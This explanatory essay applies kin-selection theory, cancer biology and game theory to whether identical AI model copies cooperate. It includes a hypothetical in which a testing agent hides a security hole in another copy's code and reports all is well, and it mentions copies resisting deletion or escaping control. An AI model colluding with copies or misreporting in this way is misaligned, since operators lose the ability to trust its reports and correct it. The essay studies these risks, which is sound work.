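# Whether identical copies of one AI model can be trusted to cooperate like kin

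## What is the argument that copies of one AI model are like kin?

A single AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, and companies now assign teams of these copies to one job. Some people who write about AI expect the copies to cooperate more readily than people do. They compare the copies to the cells of a body, which carry the same genes and cooperate closely, and reason that copies carrying the same learned numbers should cooperate too. The biological part of this argument comes from the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals and cells help their relatives even when helping makes them less likely to survive or reproduce.

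Anyone who runs copies of one model together needs to know whether copies working as a team will get in one another's way, and whether a copy assigned to check another will take its side.

### One model, three agents

A software company might rent a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece) and run three copies of it. The company connects each copy to tools for editing files, running commands and sending messages, which makes each copy an agent. One agent writes a new payment feature, another tests the code, and the third answers customers who have complained about the old version.

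All three run on the same *weights*, the learned numbers that fix how a model turns input into output. The developer settled these numbers in training, and the three agents start with identical ones, down to the last digit. Each running instance, with its own input and history, is a *copy*. What differs from copy to copy is the *context*, the text a copy has in front of it: instructions, conversation, the results that its tools return. After an hour the writing agent has read forty files of code and the complaints agent forty angry letters, so the two produce quite different things from the same weights. (Even with the same context two copies may answer differently, because most systems choose each next word partly at random.)

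A copy normally loses its context when a session ends. The company may let it keep a *memory*, meaning notes or records that it reads in later sessions. Memory doesn't change the copy's weights, but *fine-tuning*, which is further training, does. If the company fine-tunes the complaints agent on a year of letters, the resulting model is close to the original but no longer identical.

In the comparison with biology, a model's weights correspond to genes and its context to a cell's surroundings. Memory and fine-tuning are harder to place in this comparison, and much of the dispute is about them.

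### Hamilton's rule

It is not obvious why evolution should ever produce helpers. A gene that makes its bearer give away food or safety ought to lose out to a gene that makes its bearer keep them. The biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, found the way round this. Relatives tend to carry replicas of the same gene, so a gene can lose through the individual that helps and gain more through the relatives that receive the help. In the form that biologists now use, a gene for helping spreads when

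*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* is the relatedness between them.

Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. Suppose, for simplicity, that each individual has one copy of every gene and that one individual in ten carries the gene for helping. If a helper carries the gene, a random stranger has it with probability 0.10, and a clone of the helper has it for certain. A full sibling has it with probability 0.55, because half the time the two inherited the same parental gene, and otherwise the sibling's chance is one in ten. The sibling's probability exceeds the stranger's by 0.45, and the clone's exceeds it by 0.90. Dividing each difference by the clone's difference gives a relatedness of 1/2 for the sibling and 1 for the clone.

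Kin selection depends on how much more likely a relative is than a stranger to carry the same gene. *12 Misunderstandings* (Dawkins, 1979) lists as a common error the idea that selection should favour altruism towards all members of a species because they share most of their genes. Helping others makes a gene more common only if the help reaches carriers more often than average, which is impossible when everyone already carries the gene.

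Suppose helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring. The gene for helping then spreads only if the recipient gains more than two offspring when it is a full sibling, more than four when it is a half-sibling, more than eight when it is a first cousin, and more than one when it is a clone. If the recipient gains one and a half offspring, *rb* is 0.75 between full siblings, which is less than one, so the gene dies out. Between clones *rb* is 1.5, so the gene spreads.

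Hamilton worked out when selection favours taking from relatives as well as giving to them. It favours robbing a sibling if the robber can use at least half of what the sibling loses. An individual that robbed its clone would only break even genetically if it wasted nothing, and since theft usually wastes something, selection would act against the gene behind it. The argument that AI copies are like kin relies on this result, that clones gain nothing genetically by stealing from each other, more than on any other in the theory.

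The same arithmetic explains how a body cell can give up its own reproduction. Only the germ line, the cells that become eggs and sperm, leaves descendants outside the body, but it carries a skin cell's genes too. If a skin cell forgoes ten descendants and this lets the germ line leave eleven more, the result is more copies of the skin cell's genes. (Sex halves what any one egg or sperm carries, but it does so for all the body's genes alike.) If the skin cell and the germ cells were related by only one half, eleven would be far too few, and the skin cell's line would do better reproducing on its own.

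### Clones in nature

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, used the theory to predict that clones would show "the highest degree of mutual altruism" and no competition that harms the whole. He thought the bodies of many-celled organisms were good confirmation. He also cited *Volvox*, a green alga that lives as a hollow ball of cells, most of which never reproduce. In the species he describes, the ball has about 10,000 cells, separated from a single founding cell by only 14 rounds of division. He borrowed another example from two marine biologists, who contrasted barnacles with clonal zooids (the small connected units that make up, for instance, a Portuguese man-of-war). Barnacles each come from a separate egg and settle in dense crowds, where the smothered ones die wastefully. In a colony of zooids, the unsuccessful units dissolve back into the colony, which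 presumably uses their material to grow elsewhere.

Aphids are an example of clones that defend each other. Some species live in galls, which are swellings they induce on plants. One female founds the gall and fills it with daughters without mating. In some of these species, some daughters become soldiers, which attack intruders and never breed. Since all the daughters are clones, a soldier that dies defending the gall saves sisters with exactly the same genes as her own.

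*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) systematically compares 168 species, which is stronger evidence than single cases that may have been chosen because they fit. In 149 of the species, new cells stay with the parent cell, so the group is a clone. In the other 19, separate cells come together, as slime moulds do when food runs out, and the group may be genetically mixed. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had become obligately multicellular, meaning that they can't complete their life cycle as single cells. None of the five aggregating lineages had. Clonal species also had about six times as many types of cell and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells, which help the group but don't reproduce.

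This is good evidence, but Fisher and colleagues note its limits. Multicellularity evolved only a few times, so the comparison rests on 17 lineages. Clonal groups were about a hundred times larger on average, but the difference was not statistically significant because there were so few origins and so much variation. Fisher and colleagues also inferred relatedness from life histories rather than measuring it. Relatedness can be as high as 0.98 in some aggregating groups, which makes it more striking that no aggregating lineage became obligately multicellular.

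Group life can also evolve without clones. A young termite whose parents mate for life is as closely related to its siblings as to any young of its own, so it loses nothing by rearing siblings instead, and a small gain in efficiency is enough to keep it at home. (The factor of two above applied to a helper that lets its sibling breed more, whereas this one lets its parents breed more.) Fisher and colleagues find that this equality between helping and breeding lies behind the great transitions to group life. Clonality and strict lifelong monogamy both guarantee it.

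Hamilton himself raised a problem with this argument. Free-living organisms that reproduce without sex compete with one another about as hard as sexual ones do, and altruism among them is hard to find. He offered several explanations. One is that populations that look clonal may not be, because biologists keep discovering sex in species they had thought asexual. Another is that mutations gradually make clones less related, though this effect is slow. If each division carries a chance *m* of mutation, two cells that are each *n* divisions from their common ancestor still share a given gene with probability (1 − *m*)^(2*n*). With *m* at one in 100,000, clones take tens of thousands of generations to become as distant as siblings. The explanation that matters most for AI is that a new mutant has no relatives at the mutated gene, however similar the rest of its genome is to its neighbors'. A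 selfish mutation therefore has an immediate advantage, and its disadvantages appear only later, when its carriers have become common enough to harm one another.

In eusocial species, some members of a colony give up breeding to help others breed. Nowak (2010), in *Evolution of eusociality*, points out that vast numbers of animal species reproduce clonally, yet the gall-making aphids are the only major clonal group known to have become eusocial. He uses this in a wider argument against the idea that relatedness drives the evolution of such societies, though one can accept the count without accepting that argument. A relatedness of 1 favors helping as much as relatedness can, but helping must still bring some benefit, and a gene for it must still arise and spread.

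### From cells to copies

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises, each resting on the one before. The last of them doubles as the conclusion.

1. Copies with the same weights have the same dispositions: put in the same situation, they would act in the same way.
2. Copies with the same dispositions have the same interests.
3. Copies with the same interests have nothing to gain by defection, which means gaining at the expense of a group that one belongs to and benefits from.
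4. So copies of one model cooperate.

The first premise is the most secure, because the weights determine how the model acts in a given situation, apart from some randomness in its choice of words. Its weakness is the phrase "in the same situation", since three agents working on three different jobs are never in the same one.

Biology doesn't help with the step from dispositions to interests. Biologists use a cell's "interests" as shorthand for whatever would multiply its genes, so two cells with the same genes have the same interests by definition. An AI copy has no such built-in measure. Its interests, if the word applies, are the outcomes it works to bring about, which depend on its training and instructions.

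Suppose the software company's writing agent could take an hour of computing time that the testing agent needs. The hour is worth 3 units to the writer's task and 5 to the tester's. Under Hamilton's rule, the writer should leave the hour alone if *r* × 5 exceeds 3, so any *r* above 0.6 is enough, including a value of 1. Here *r* has to measure how much the tester's result counts in the writer's decisions, which we can't learn from the share of weights they have in common. Hamilton wrote that an individual will *seem* to value its neighbours' fitness in proportion to relatedness, because selection over many generations has kept the genes that produce such behaviour. The writing agent was not produced by competition among agents based on how they treated their copies. If it counts the tester's result as fully as its own, training or instructions must have made it do so. Identical weights don't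 ensure this, since each copy can still have only the goal that its own task succeed.

If copies do share their interests, the third premise is hard to reject. When the writer and the tester both work for the success of the whole project, the writer's own goal implies that it should leave an hour to the tester if the tester can make better use of it. This parallels the case of the thief who can only break even. The final step requires more than shared interests, because agents that share a goal may still lack the information to act on it together.

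### Who has argued it

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) comes closest to a full statement of the argument. It discusses whole brain emulations, hypothetical software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. A company could save an emulation and run as many copies as it had computers for. The copies would at first share the original's "motives, loyalties, and dispositions", and copies with stable, identical motivations could solve collective action problems without a legal system to enforce their promises. Shulman calls the result a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. For example, they would accept an arrangement in which their owner gets the best work by saving an emulation when it is fresh, running a copy for an hour or so, then deleting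 that copy and starting another.

Shulman, however, treats cooperation as a trait that some lineages of identical copies have and others lack. He expects experience to change the copies' values, so he proposes deleting each copy before it has had time to drift. In his account, the owner also tests copies exhaustively in staged situations before relying on them. Throughout the paper, he contrasts superorganisms with "self-concerned" emulations, which can also have exact copies but which he expects to resist deletion and put their own survival first. He also considers an emulation that cares about the copies it will make of itself, though those copies may not care about one another. If it cares equally about two copies, it has a reason to alter them, because the best outcome for it is that they care equally about each other. Cooperation spreads because the lineages that have it do more work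 for the money and outbid the others for computers. This account is much closer to Hamilton's actual reasoning than the four premises are.

In a seminar abstract from the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) extended the argument from emulations to intelligent programs in general and compared the superorganisms they might form to social insects. He again expected copies to diverge after copying.

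The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that copies of one trained emulation will find it easier to agree on values and can therefore coordinate "a bit better", but he doubts that the benefit goes much further. Even a perfect match of values, he writes, "is consistent with quite poor coordination", which challenges the last step of the argument. Copies that adapt to different tasks may become hard to merge again, and an owner who keeps resetting them to one saved state gives up what they have learned. Hanson would get most of the gains from property rights, contracts and trade, which work between strangers. A society of emulations would need these anyway, at least to stop copies of one person from robbing copies of another. He does agree with Shulman that copies of the same worker cooperate better than strangers.

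More recent writers base the kinship argument on natural selection. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel argues that language models already meet the conditions for evolution because they vary, modified versions inherit most of their parent's traits, and developers copy some versions far more than others. The essay lists kin recognition and cooperation among the traits that selection might favour in models that escape human control, since AIs that coordinate with similar models might multiply faster than those that work alone. This is a conjecture about a future population, and it gives no reason to expect that copies a company runs today will help one another.

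In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) argues that today's large language models change through retraining and persist without reproducing independently. If AI systems came to reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, he expects that their interests could diverge from those of their human partners, and that someone would need a way to police the conflict. He does not claim that copies of one model would behave like kin.

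Nobody cited here defends the four premises as they stand. Shulman comes closest but adds deletion and testing, Hanson grants a modest advantage, and the evolutionary versions depend on selection that has not yet acted on copies as it did on cells. The strong form is still useful because the comparison with a body, taken alone, suggests it, and because setting out its steps makes clear which one each piece of evidence bears on.

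### Two senses of trust

Trusting copies to cooperate can mean trusting that they will not work against one another, or that their cooperation will serve the people who run them. Even if every premise holds, the kinship argument concerns only the first kind of trust.

Reliable cooperation among copies makes their shared goals matter more. Suppose the writing agent leaves a security hole in the payment feature, and the testing agent finds it but reports that all is well, to protect its copy from a failure. The two have cooperated perfectly, and the company is worse off than if they had been rivals. Similarly, Hamilton counts social insects' fierceness towards anyone who disturbs the nest among the most conspicuous features of their altruism. Shulman thought that billions of copies with matching values could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, and that such a workforce might uphold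 a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

The standing objection to this argument is cancer. All the cells in a body descend from a single cell, yet some can acquire changes, pass them on to their daughter cells and multiply at the body's expense. Identical starting weights likewise do not guarantee that copies of a model will keep cooperating once they have read, remembered and learned different things.

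## How does cancer arise among cells that share one genome?

The cells of a human body start out with the same DNA, but differences accumulate because cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA and repair damage to it. Cancer usually begins when one of these mistakes lets a cell's descendants multiply slightly faster than the cells around them. From then on, natural selection acts among the body's cells, and it usually takes decades to produce a tumour.

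### From a copying error to a tumour

A human cell contains about six billion letters of DNA, and it makes roughly one to eight single-letter errors each time it divides, according to *Reconstruction of cell diversity and cell lineages from somatic mutations*. Chemical damage adds more. Pan, Maslov and Vijg (2026), in *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease*, cite an estimate that ordinary reactions with water remove about 10,000 letters a day from a mammalian cell's DNA. The cell repairs nearly all of this damage, but it occasionally inserts a wrong letter, which becomes a permanent change called a mutation. This is presumably why neurons, which hardly ever divide, still gain 12 to 21 mutations a year.

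Other tissues gain mutations faster or more slowly. Pan and colleagues collect yearly figures of about 13 mutations per cell in muscle stem cells, 25 in one kind of white blood cell, 28 in the airways of non-smokers, 91 in the airways of smokers and 52 in the liver. In *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025) studied the lining of the mouth in 1,042 people and put the rate at about 23 a year. At that rate, a sixty-year-old's cheek cell differs from the fertilised egg at some 1,400 places, or about one DNA letter in four million.

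Most of these changes do not affect how the cell behaves. In healthy adult tissue, the number of cells stays roughly constant because, on average, one of the two daughters of each division dies or stops dividing. A *driver mutation* causes slightly more than half of the daughters to keep dividing, so the number of cells grows. The other mutations in a tumour are *passengers*, which do not affect growth and become common only because they are in the same cell as a driver.

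Suppose a driver gives a 1% advantage per division, so that 100 cells become 101, on average, after each round. A clone that starts from one cell then has an expected size of

*e*^(*st*)

where *s* is the advantage, here 0.01, and *t* is the number of rounds. The clone reaches a billion cells, which is a tumour of about a gram, when *t* equals ln(10⁹)/*s*, or 20.7/0.01: about 2,070 rounds. If the cells divide every three days, this takes 17 years. If they divide every four, it takes 23.

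Researchers can't directly observe a 1% advantage in a living person, so they estimate *s* indirectly. In *Accumulation of driver and passenger mutations during tumor progression*, Bozic, Antal and colleagues (2010) used passengers as a clock. Passengers build up at a steady rate, while drivers arrive faster as the clone's growth speeds up. The number of passengers that accompany a given number of drivers therefore depends on how large an advantage each driver gives. Bozic and colleagues fitted this relation to 14 brain tumours and nine pancreatic cancers, and estimated an advantage of about 0.4% from each set. A clone with one driver of that strength would need about 5,200 rounds to reach a billion cells, or 43 years at three days a round.

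Bozic and colleagues then tested their estimate of the advantage on different patients, people who inherit one broken copy of a gene called APC and grow many polyps in the colon. For one clinical study, their model predicted patients aged 25 on average, with 35 polyps about 3.1 mm across. The real patients were 24 on average and had 41 polyps about 3.2 mm across. The predicted age rose to 38 when the researchers halved the advantage and fell to 14 when they doubled it. The model did worse on a group of young patients who had no polyps at the start. It predicted 1.5 new polyps per patient over four years, but doctors found 6.7.

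I would not lean hard on 0.4%, though.

The estimate depends heavily on the model. Beerenwinkel, Antal and colleagues (2007) had earlier estimated about 1% in *Genetic progression and the waiting time to cancer*. In the model in *Most cancers carry a substantial deleterious load due to Hill-Robertson interference*, a typical tumour has five drivers, each with an advantage of about 19%, nearly fifty times Bozic's figure. That model also assumes that many passengers slightly harm the cells that carry them, and the drivers have to outweigh this harm.

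A single driver is rarely enough for cancer. In Bozic's model a cell with *k* drivers has an advantage of *ks*, and the average wait between the first lasting cell with *k* drivers and the first with *k* + 1 is

(*T*/*ks*) × ln(2*ks*/*u*)

where *T* is the time between divisions and *u* is the chance that a division produces a new driver. Bozic and colleagues count about 34,000 places in the genome where a mutation could act as a driver, which makes *u* about 3.4 in 100,000. With an advantage of 0.4% and a division every three days, the second driver takes 11 years to arrive, the third another six and the fourth another four and a half. Each wait is shorter because each new clone grows faster than the one it came from.

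These are averages, and outcomes vary widely by chance. A cell with one driver has a probability of about 2*s*, or 0.8%, of founding a lasting lineage. Otherwise, its few descendants all die or stop dividing by chance. In six runs of the simulation with identical settings, one simulated patient had fewer than 100,000 tumour cells when the second driver appeared after 20 years, while another had more than 100 billion by year 25.

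The last step is invasion. A growth counts as cancer once its cells break through the membrane beneath their tissue or settle elsewhere in the body. Cancer cells clear a path by releasing enzymes that digest the material around them. Selection may also favour movement. In a computer model that the cancer researcher Athena Aktipis describes in Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, cells that used up their surroundings faster evolved a greater tendency to move.

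Many clones never become cancer. Lawson and colleagues found that 10 to 20% of cheek cells in older people carry a driver mutation, in thousands of tiny patches that are not cancer. Mutations in the gene NOTCH1 are the most common. They occur in about 10% of cheek cells in people aged 65 to 85, but in only 16% of head and neck cancers. Mutations in TP53, a gene that helps to stop damaged cells from dividing, occur in 3% of cheek cells but 69% of those cancers. So a mutation can help a cell outgrow its neighbours without bringing it much nearer to cancer.

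The number of drivers in a fully developed tumour depends on which changes count as drivers. *Pan-cancer analysis of whole genomes* (Aaltonen, Abascal and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,658 tumours and found an average of four or five drivers in each, with none in about 5%. *Comprehensive patient-level classification and quantification of driver events in TCGA PanCanAtlas cohorts* (Vyatkin, Otnyukov and colleagues, 2022) also counted events such as the loss or gain of whole chromosomes, and found an average of 12. By either count, only a few of the thousands of changes in a cancer cell separate it from a healthy one.

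### Cancer as cheating

Biologists who study cooperation describe cancer as cheating, which the kinship argument calls defection. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, define cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that benefits the cheater. The rules are behaviours that genes produce, and the definition does not imply that a cell intends to cheat or has evolved a strategy for it. The paper lists five kinds of cooperation that a multicellular body needs, and cancer disrupts all five.

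| Kind of cooperation | In a healthy body | In cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Cells divide only when signals from the body permit it | Cells go on dividing regardless |
| Controlled death | Damaged or unneeded cells kill themselves | These cells survive |
| Division of labour | Cells take on the form and work of their tissue | Cells lose that form and stop doing the work |
| Sharing of resources | Food and oxygen reach all cells | Tumours draw in extra blood vessels and use more |
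| Upkeep of surroundings | Cells clear waste and maintain the material between them | Cells foul that material and break it down |

Aktipis and colleagues looked for the same failures in all seven branches of life that have evolved complex bodies, including plants, fungi and seaweeds. They found a breakdown in the division of labour in every form of multicellular life. In the saguaro cactus, for example, mutant cells at the growing tip can multiply until the tip fans out into a crest. The crested cactus often flowers badly and suffers more from disease and injury.

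Natural selection can favour a cell lineage that kills the body it lives in and then dies with it. Selection among cells requires only that they differ, that they pass on their differences, and that these differences affect how many descendants they leave. A clone that outgrows its neighbours becomes more common, and a death thirty years away can't change which cells are dividing now. Hamilton made the same point about new selfish mutations.

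Selection among whole bodies works against cancer by favoring inherited genes that make it rare, or delay it until the body has reproduced. It doesn't act on a driver mutation that arises in a skin cell, because that mutation never gets into an egg or sperm and disappears when the body dies.

Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, note that cancer cells die out with their host except in transmissible cancers, whose living cells pass from one animal to another. Tasmanian devils give each other a facial tumour by biting, and dogs pass on a venereal tumour when they mate. These cancers have become parasites that can outlive the animal they arose in. The cells of the dog tumour descend from a dog that died thousands of years ago.

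Ordinary cancer matters more for the kinship argument, whose third premise is that copies with the same interests have nothing to gain by defecting. Nobody gains from ordinary cancer in the long run, including the cancer lineage, yet the lineage still defects. The lack of a long-run gain would prevent copies from defecting only if it affected what they do in the short run.

### Cooperation among tumour cells

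Cells that have stopped cooperating with the body can still cooperate with one another. Some tumour cells release a signal that makes new blood vessels grow, and the vessels also feed neighbours that release nothing. Capp and colleagues describe several experimental examples. In one kind of brain tumour, cells with a mutant growth receptor release substances that make cells without the mutation multiply. In a breast cancer model, the tumour expanded fully only when two clones were present, because one depended on a growth signal that the other produced. Melanoma cells that spread weakly can take up particles from a clone that spreads strongly, and then begin to spread more themselves. Clusters of tumour cells in the blood are 23 to 50 times more likely than single cells to start a new tumour, according to a study that Aktipis cites in Scientific American.

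Behaviour is cooperation in the strict sense only if it evolved at least partly because it helps others, and some of the help between tumour cells does not meet that test. A cell that attracts a blood vessel for its own benefit will also feed its neighbours, whether or not feeding them affects its own success. Capp and colleagues think that much of what looks like cooperation between different clones could be this kind of by-product. In late tumours, the clones can differ so much that some biologists regard them as separate species. Kinship would then explain little of the help between them.

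Kinship may explain more of the cooperation among cancer cells within a single clone. Aktipis reports that in her group's computer models, such cooperation evolves more readily when cells interact with their own genetic clones. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that selection among colonies of cancer cells could produce something like a new body, in which some cells restrain their own division and support the ones that keep dividing. This is still a hypothesis. By the same logic, some cells in the tumour should evolve to cheat by using the shared blood supply and growth signals without contributing to them. Capp and colleagues note that such cells could drive the cooperating ones to extinction.

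This kind of cooperation does not help the patient. It is similar to the testing agent hiding the security hole in the writing agent's code.

### Does cancer refute the argument?

If cancer cells defect because they have mutated, cancer is consistent with Hamilton's rule, because the rule depends on relatedness at the mutated gene. Two cheek cells in a sixty-year-old may match at all but a few thousand of their six billion DNA letters. But if one of them has a new driver mutation that makes it ignore the signal to stop dividing, its neighbours are no more likely to carry that mutation than any other cell in the body, so relatedness (*r*) at that gene is zero.

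When *r* is zero, *rb* is zero however much the neighbours would gain from restraint, so the rule predicts that the mutant will go on dividing. Once the mutant's descendants surround it, *r* at that gene rises again among them, and helping one another can satisfy the rule. The same inequality can explain both the mutant's defection from the body and some of the cooperation within the tumour.

On this reading, cancer threatens the condition shared by all four premises of the kinship argument, that the copies have and keep the same weights, but it doesn't refute the premises themselves. The body is a discouraging precedent, since its cells have almost identical genomes and a few changes in the wrong places are enough to cause cancer. *Analysis of 10,478 cancer genomes identifies candidate driver genes* lists 330 genes, out of about 20,000, in which such changes may matter. An overall measure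 of similarity between genomes or weights would miss these changes. However, computers copy files far more reliably than cells copy DNA, so a model's weights don't pick up errors each time someone starts a new copy. A defender of the argument can fairly say that copies are safer than cells in this respect, at least until someone fine-tunes them.

### Tumours without a driver mutation

That defence holds only if cells need a mutation to turn cancerous. But a cell's behaviour also depends on which of its genes are switched on, and a cell can pass these settings to its daughters without any change in its DNA. Biologists call changes in these settings *epigenetic*. They are one kind of *heritable difference*, a difference passed on when a cell or an AI copy is reproduced.

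*Transient loss of Polycomb components induces an epigenetic cancer fate* (Parreno, Loubiere and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an epigenetic change could start a tumour by itself. Polycomb proteins keep certain genes switched off, including many that direct early development. The researchers engineered fruit flies so that temperature controlled one of these proteins, called PH, in the larval tissue that later becomes the eye. At 29°C the cells destroyed the messenger RNA for PH, and the protein was gone within a day. At 18°C they made PH again, and it was back within two days.

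After one day without PH, every eye tissue that the researchers examined became a tumour, even though PH had returned to its normal level. They repeated the experiment at least three times, with 150 tissues each time. The cells lost their orderly arrangement, failed to mature into eye cells and kept multiplying. When the researchers transplanted pieces into healthy adult flies at 18°C, the tumours kept growing through more than ten successive transplants and spread to distant organs, months after PH had returned.

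Parreno and colleagues had two reasons to think that mutations had not started these tumours. First, cells all over the tissue were copying their DNA abnormally within 24 hours, so a suitable mutation would have had to occur in most of them at once. Second, the team sequenced the DNA of 12 tumours and four healthy controls and found no gene that carried a damaging mutation in every tumour. Seven of the tumours had fewer small mutations than at least one of the controls, and about 93% of the mutations they found were in too few cells to drive a tumour of the whole tissue.

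The loss of PH had switched on many genes. Most switched off again when PH returned, but a smaller set stayed on. Some of these produce signals that make cells divide, and one, *zfh1*, stops cells from maturing. When the researchers removed PH and at the same time blocked either *zfh1* or a protein that relays the signals, the tumours grew much less. They propose that the signals help keep the genes that produce them switched on, so that the state maintains itself once it has started.

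The experiment used young, unspecialised tissue, and *Cancer can be a purely epigenetic disorder* suggests that the result may depend on this, since the fate of such cells is not yet fixed. A later experiment weakens that objection. In *A tumor-suppressive role of the PRC1 Polycomb epigenetic complex*, researchers removed related Polycomb proteins from stem-like cells in the gut of adult flies for 24 or 48 hours, and tumours formed there too. Mutations may still matter later. The transplanted tumours became more aggressive with each round, and Parreno and colleagues can't say whether genetic or epigenetic changes were responsible. Lasting loss of Polycomb proteins also damages DNA repair, as *Sustained inactivation of the Polycomb PRC1 complex induces DNA repair defects* reports.

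No one has shown the same thing in people either. Parreno and colleagues found that patients whose tumours make less of the corresponding human proteins tend to do worse, but this is only a correlation. Even in mice, watching a cancer begin without driver mutations is still an enormous challenge, according to *Evidence of Epigenetic Oncogenesis*. Aaltonen and colleagues found no driver mutations in 5% of human tumours, but this is weak evidence because the search may have missed some. Most human cancers do need mutations, as *Somatic genomics as a discovery engine for biomedicine* states. The fly experiment shows only that a cancer can start without them, but that is still relevant to whether identical AI copies can be trusted to cooperate.

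This result counts against the first premise, that copies with the same weights would act the same way in the same situation. The tumours and the healthy controls had essentially the same genes, and by the end they were at the same temperature with the same amount of PH. They behaved differently because of one day in their past. The premise can still hold if we count a cell's inherited settings as part of its situation. But then two cells are in the same situation only if their histories have left them with the same settings, and we can no longer predict how they will act from their shared genome.

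The fourth premise, that shared interests lead to cooperation, also looks doubtful if "interests" has its biological meaning. The tumour cells carried the same genes as the fly's germ line, so by that definition they had the same interests as the rest of the body, yet most of the larvae died of the tumours. A cell's behaviour depends on which genes are active in it, whether or not that behaviour helps those genes to spread.

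This case is consistent with Hamilton's rule. The rule predicts which genes will spread over many generations, so a mechanism that evolved to keep cells cooperating can still fail when an experimenter removes part of it. One can also extend the rule by measuring relatedness at any heritable difference that affects behaviour, including an epigenetic one. A cell in the tumour state shares that state with its daughters but not with the healthy tissue around it, just as it would share a driver mutation. But the extended rule gives less support to anyone who wants to trust copies of an AI model because their weights are identical. The copies could still differ in something else they carry from one session to the next, such as a memory.

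## Do copies with the same weights want the same things?

A company can prevent most of the differences that cause problems within a body. It can start two copies of a model from the same file, give them no memories and delete them an hour later. These copies have the same weights and so, according to the first premise of the kinship argument, the same dispositions. The second premise, that copies with the same dispositions have the same interests, can be false even when the weights are identical.

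Cells with the same genes have the same interests by definition, but an AI copy's aims depend on its training and instructions. It may care a great deal about another copy's success or not at all, depending largely on whether its goal refers specifically to itself.

### Goals that refer to their holder

Suppose two copies are looking for the same bug. If each has the goal "the bug is fixed", a fix by either one meets both goals, so the copy that finds the cause first has good reason to tell the other. But if each has the goal "I get credit for the fix", only one can succeed. The copy that finds the cause is then better off keeping quiet until its fix is ready, and might gain even more by sending the other a false lead.

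The second goal has the same wording in both copies and may come from the same weights, but "I" refers to a different copy each time. Copy A's goal is that A gets the credit, and copy B's goal is that B gets it. Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" *indexical* because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. An *indexical goal* refers to its holder, while an *impartial goal* describes a result that is the same whoever holds the goal. One can tell them apart by replacing the pronouns with names and checking whether the two copies still have the same goal.

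Many ordinary instructions are indexical, such as "Do what the user asks," which refers to a different user in each conversation. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of one model to haggle over a car, each copy has the goal of getting its own user a good price, and a better price for one user is a worse price for the other. Copies with identical weights can therefore have conflicting goals, though how they behave in such a conflict is a question for experiments.

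### What "I" might refer to

Two copies that each think "I want credit" have conflicting goals only if "I" means the individual copy, and it might mean something larger. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, compares AI systems with Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. You can cut down one trunk without felling the others, yet the whole grove is arguably one organism. Kulveit thinks it is just as unclear what counts as one AI. It could be, for example, a single conversation, the weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates.

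The character, or persona, is another candidate. The weights that produce a helpful character called Claude could also produce a sneaky one, which Kulveit calls Fraud, and fine-tuning could probably recreate Claude's character on another model's weights. The widest candidate Kulveit suggests is all AIs with similar training, which might act as a loose collective.

The answer affects whose success would satisfy a copy that wants credit for itself:

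| What "I" refers to | Another fresh copy | A fine-tuned copy | The next model in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| This session | No | No | No |
| These exact weights | Yes | No | No |
| The persona | Yes, if it has the same persona | Yes, if the persona survives fine-tuning | Yes, if the persona carries over |
| The model family | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second premise holds if "I" refers to the weights, because then even a selfish copy wants every other fresh copy to succeed. It fails if "I" refers to the session. Kulveit writes that the results of game theory depend "heavily on how you identify the players". He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fence for points. You won't easily get a real fight, because one brain knows what both hands are about to do. By contrast, two copies in separate sessions have the same weights, but neither knows what the other is doing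 unless they exchange messages or read the same records.

Hebbar (2024) distinguishes several ways two actions can be connected in *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*. They might come from the same weights, the same context, or processes with access to the same memory, or they might earn the same reward in training. Any of these can occur without the others. In Hebbar's example, one model plays the red, blue and green players of a game within a single context. If the trainer reinforces red's moves using only red's score, training gives red no direct incentive to help green, although the same weights choose both players' moves. A trainer could also let two different companies' models take turns in a conversation and reward them as a single player, which would give them an incentive to help each other despite their different weights.

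Nobody has established which of these selves, if any, a given model's goals refer to. Asking the model may not settle it, since Kulveit warns that a model's behaviour shifts with context and that its answers to artificial dilemmas may tell us little. A comment on Hebbar's post proposes looking instead at "revealed identity", which includes whether AIs cooperate with each other roughly as one would with oneself. AIs can cooperate this way to a greater or lesser degree, and a simple game shows how high that degree has to be.

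### How much must one copy count for another?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about its own points should therefore defect, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two such players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

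Now suppose that each player is a copy that adds *r* times the other's points to its own. A copy with *r* = 0 ignores the other's points, and a copy with *r* = 1 counts them as fully as its own. Each choice is then worth the following to the copy that makes it:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3*r* | 5*r* |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + *r* |

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator if 3 + 3*r* is more than 5, so *r* must exceed 2/3. It is the better reply to a defector if 5*r* is more than 1 + *r*, so *r* must exceed only 1/4. Both conditions have the form of Hamilton's rule, since a copy that cooperates gives up 2 points to give a cooperator 3 more, or 1 point to give a defector 4 more.

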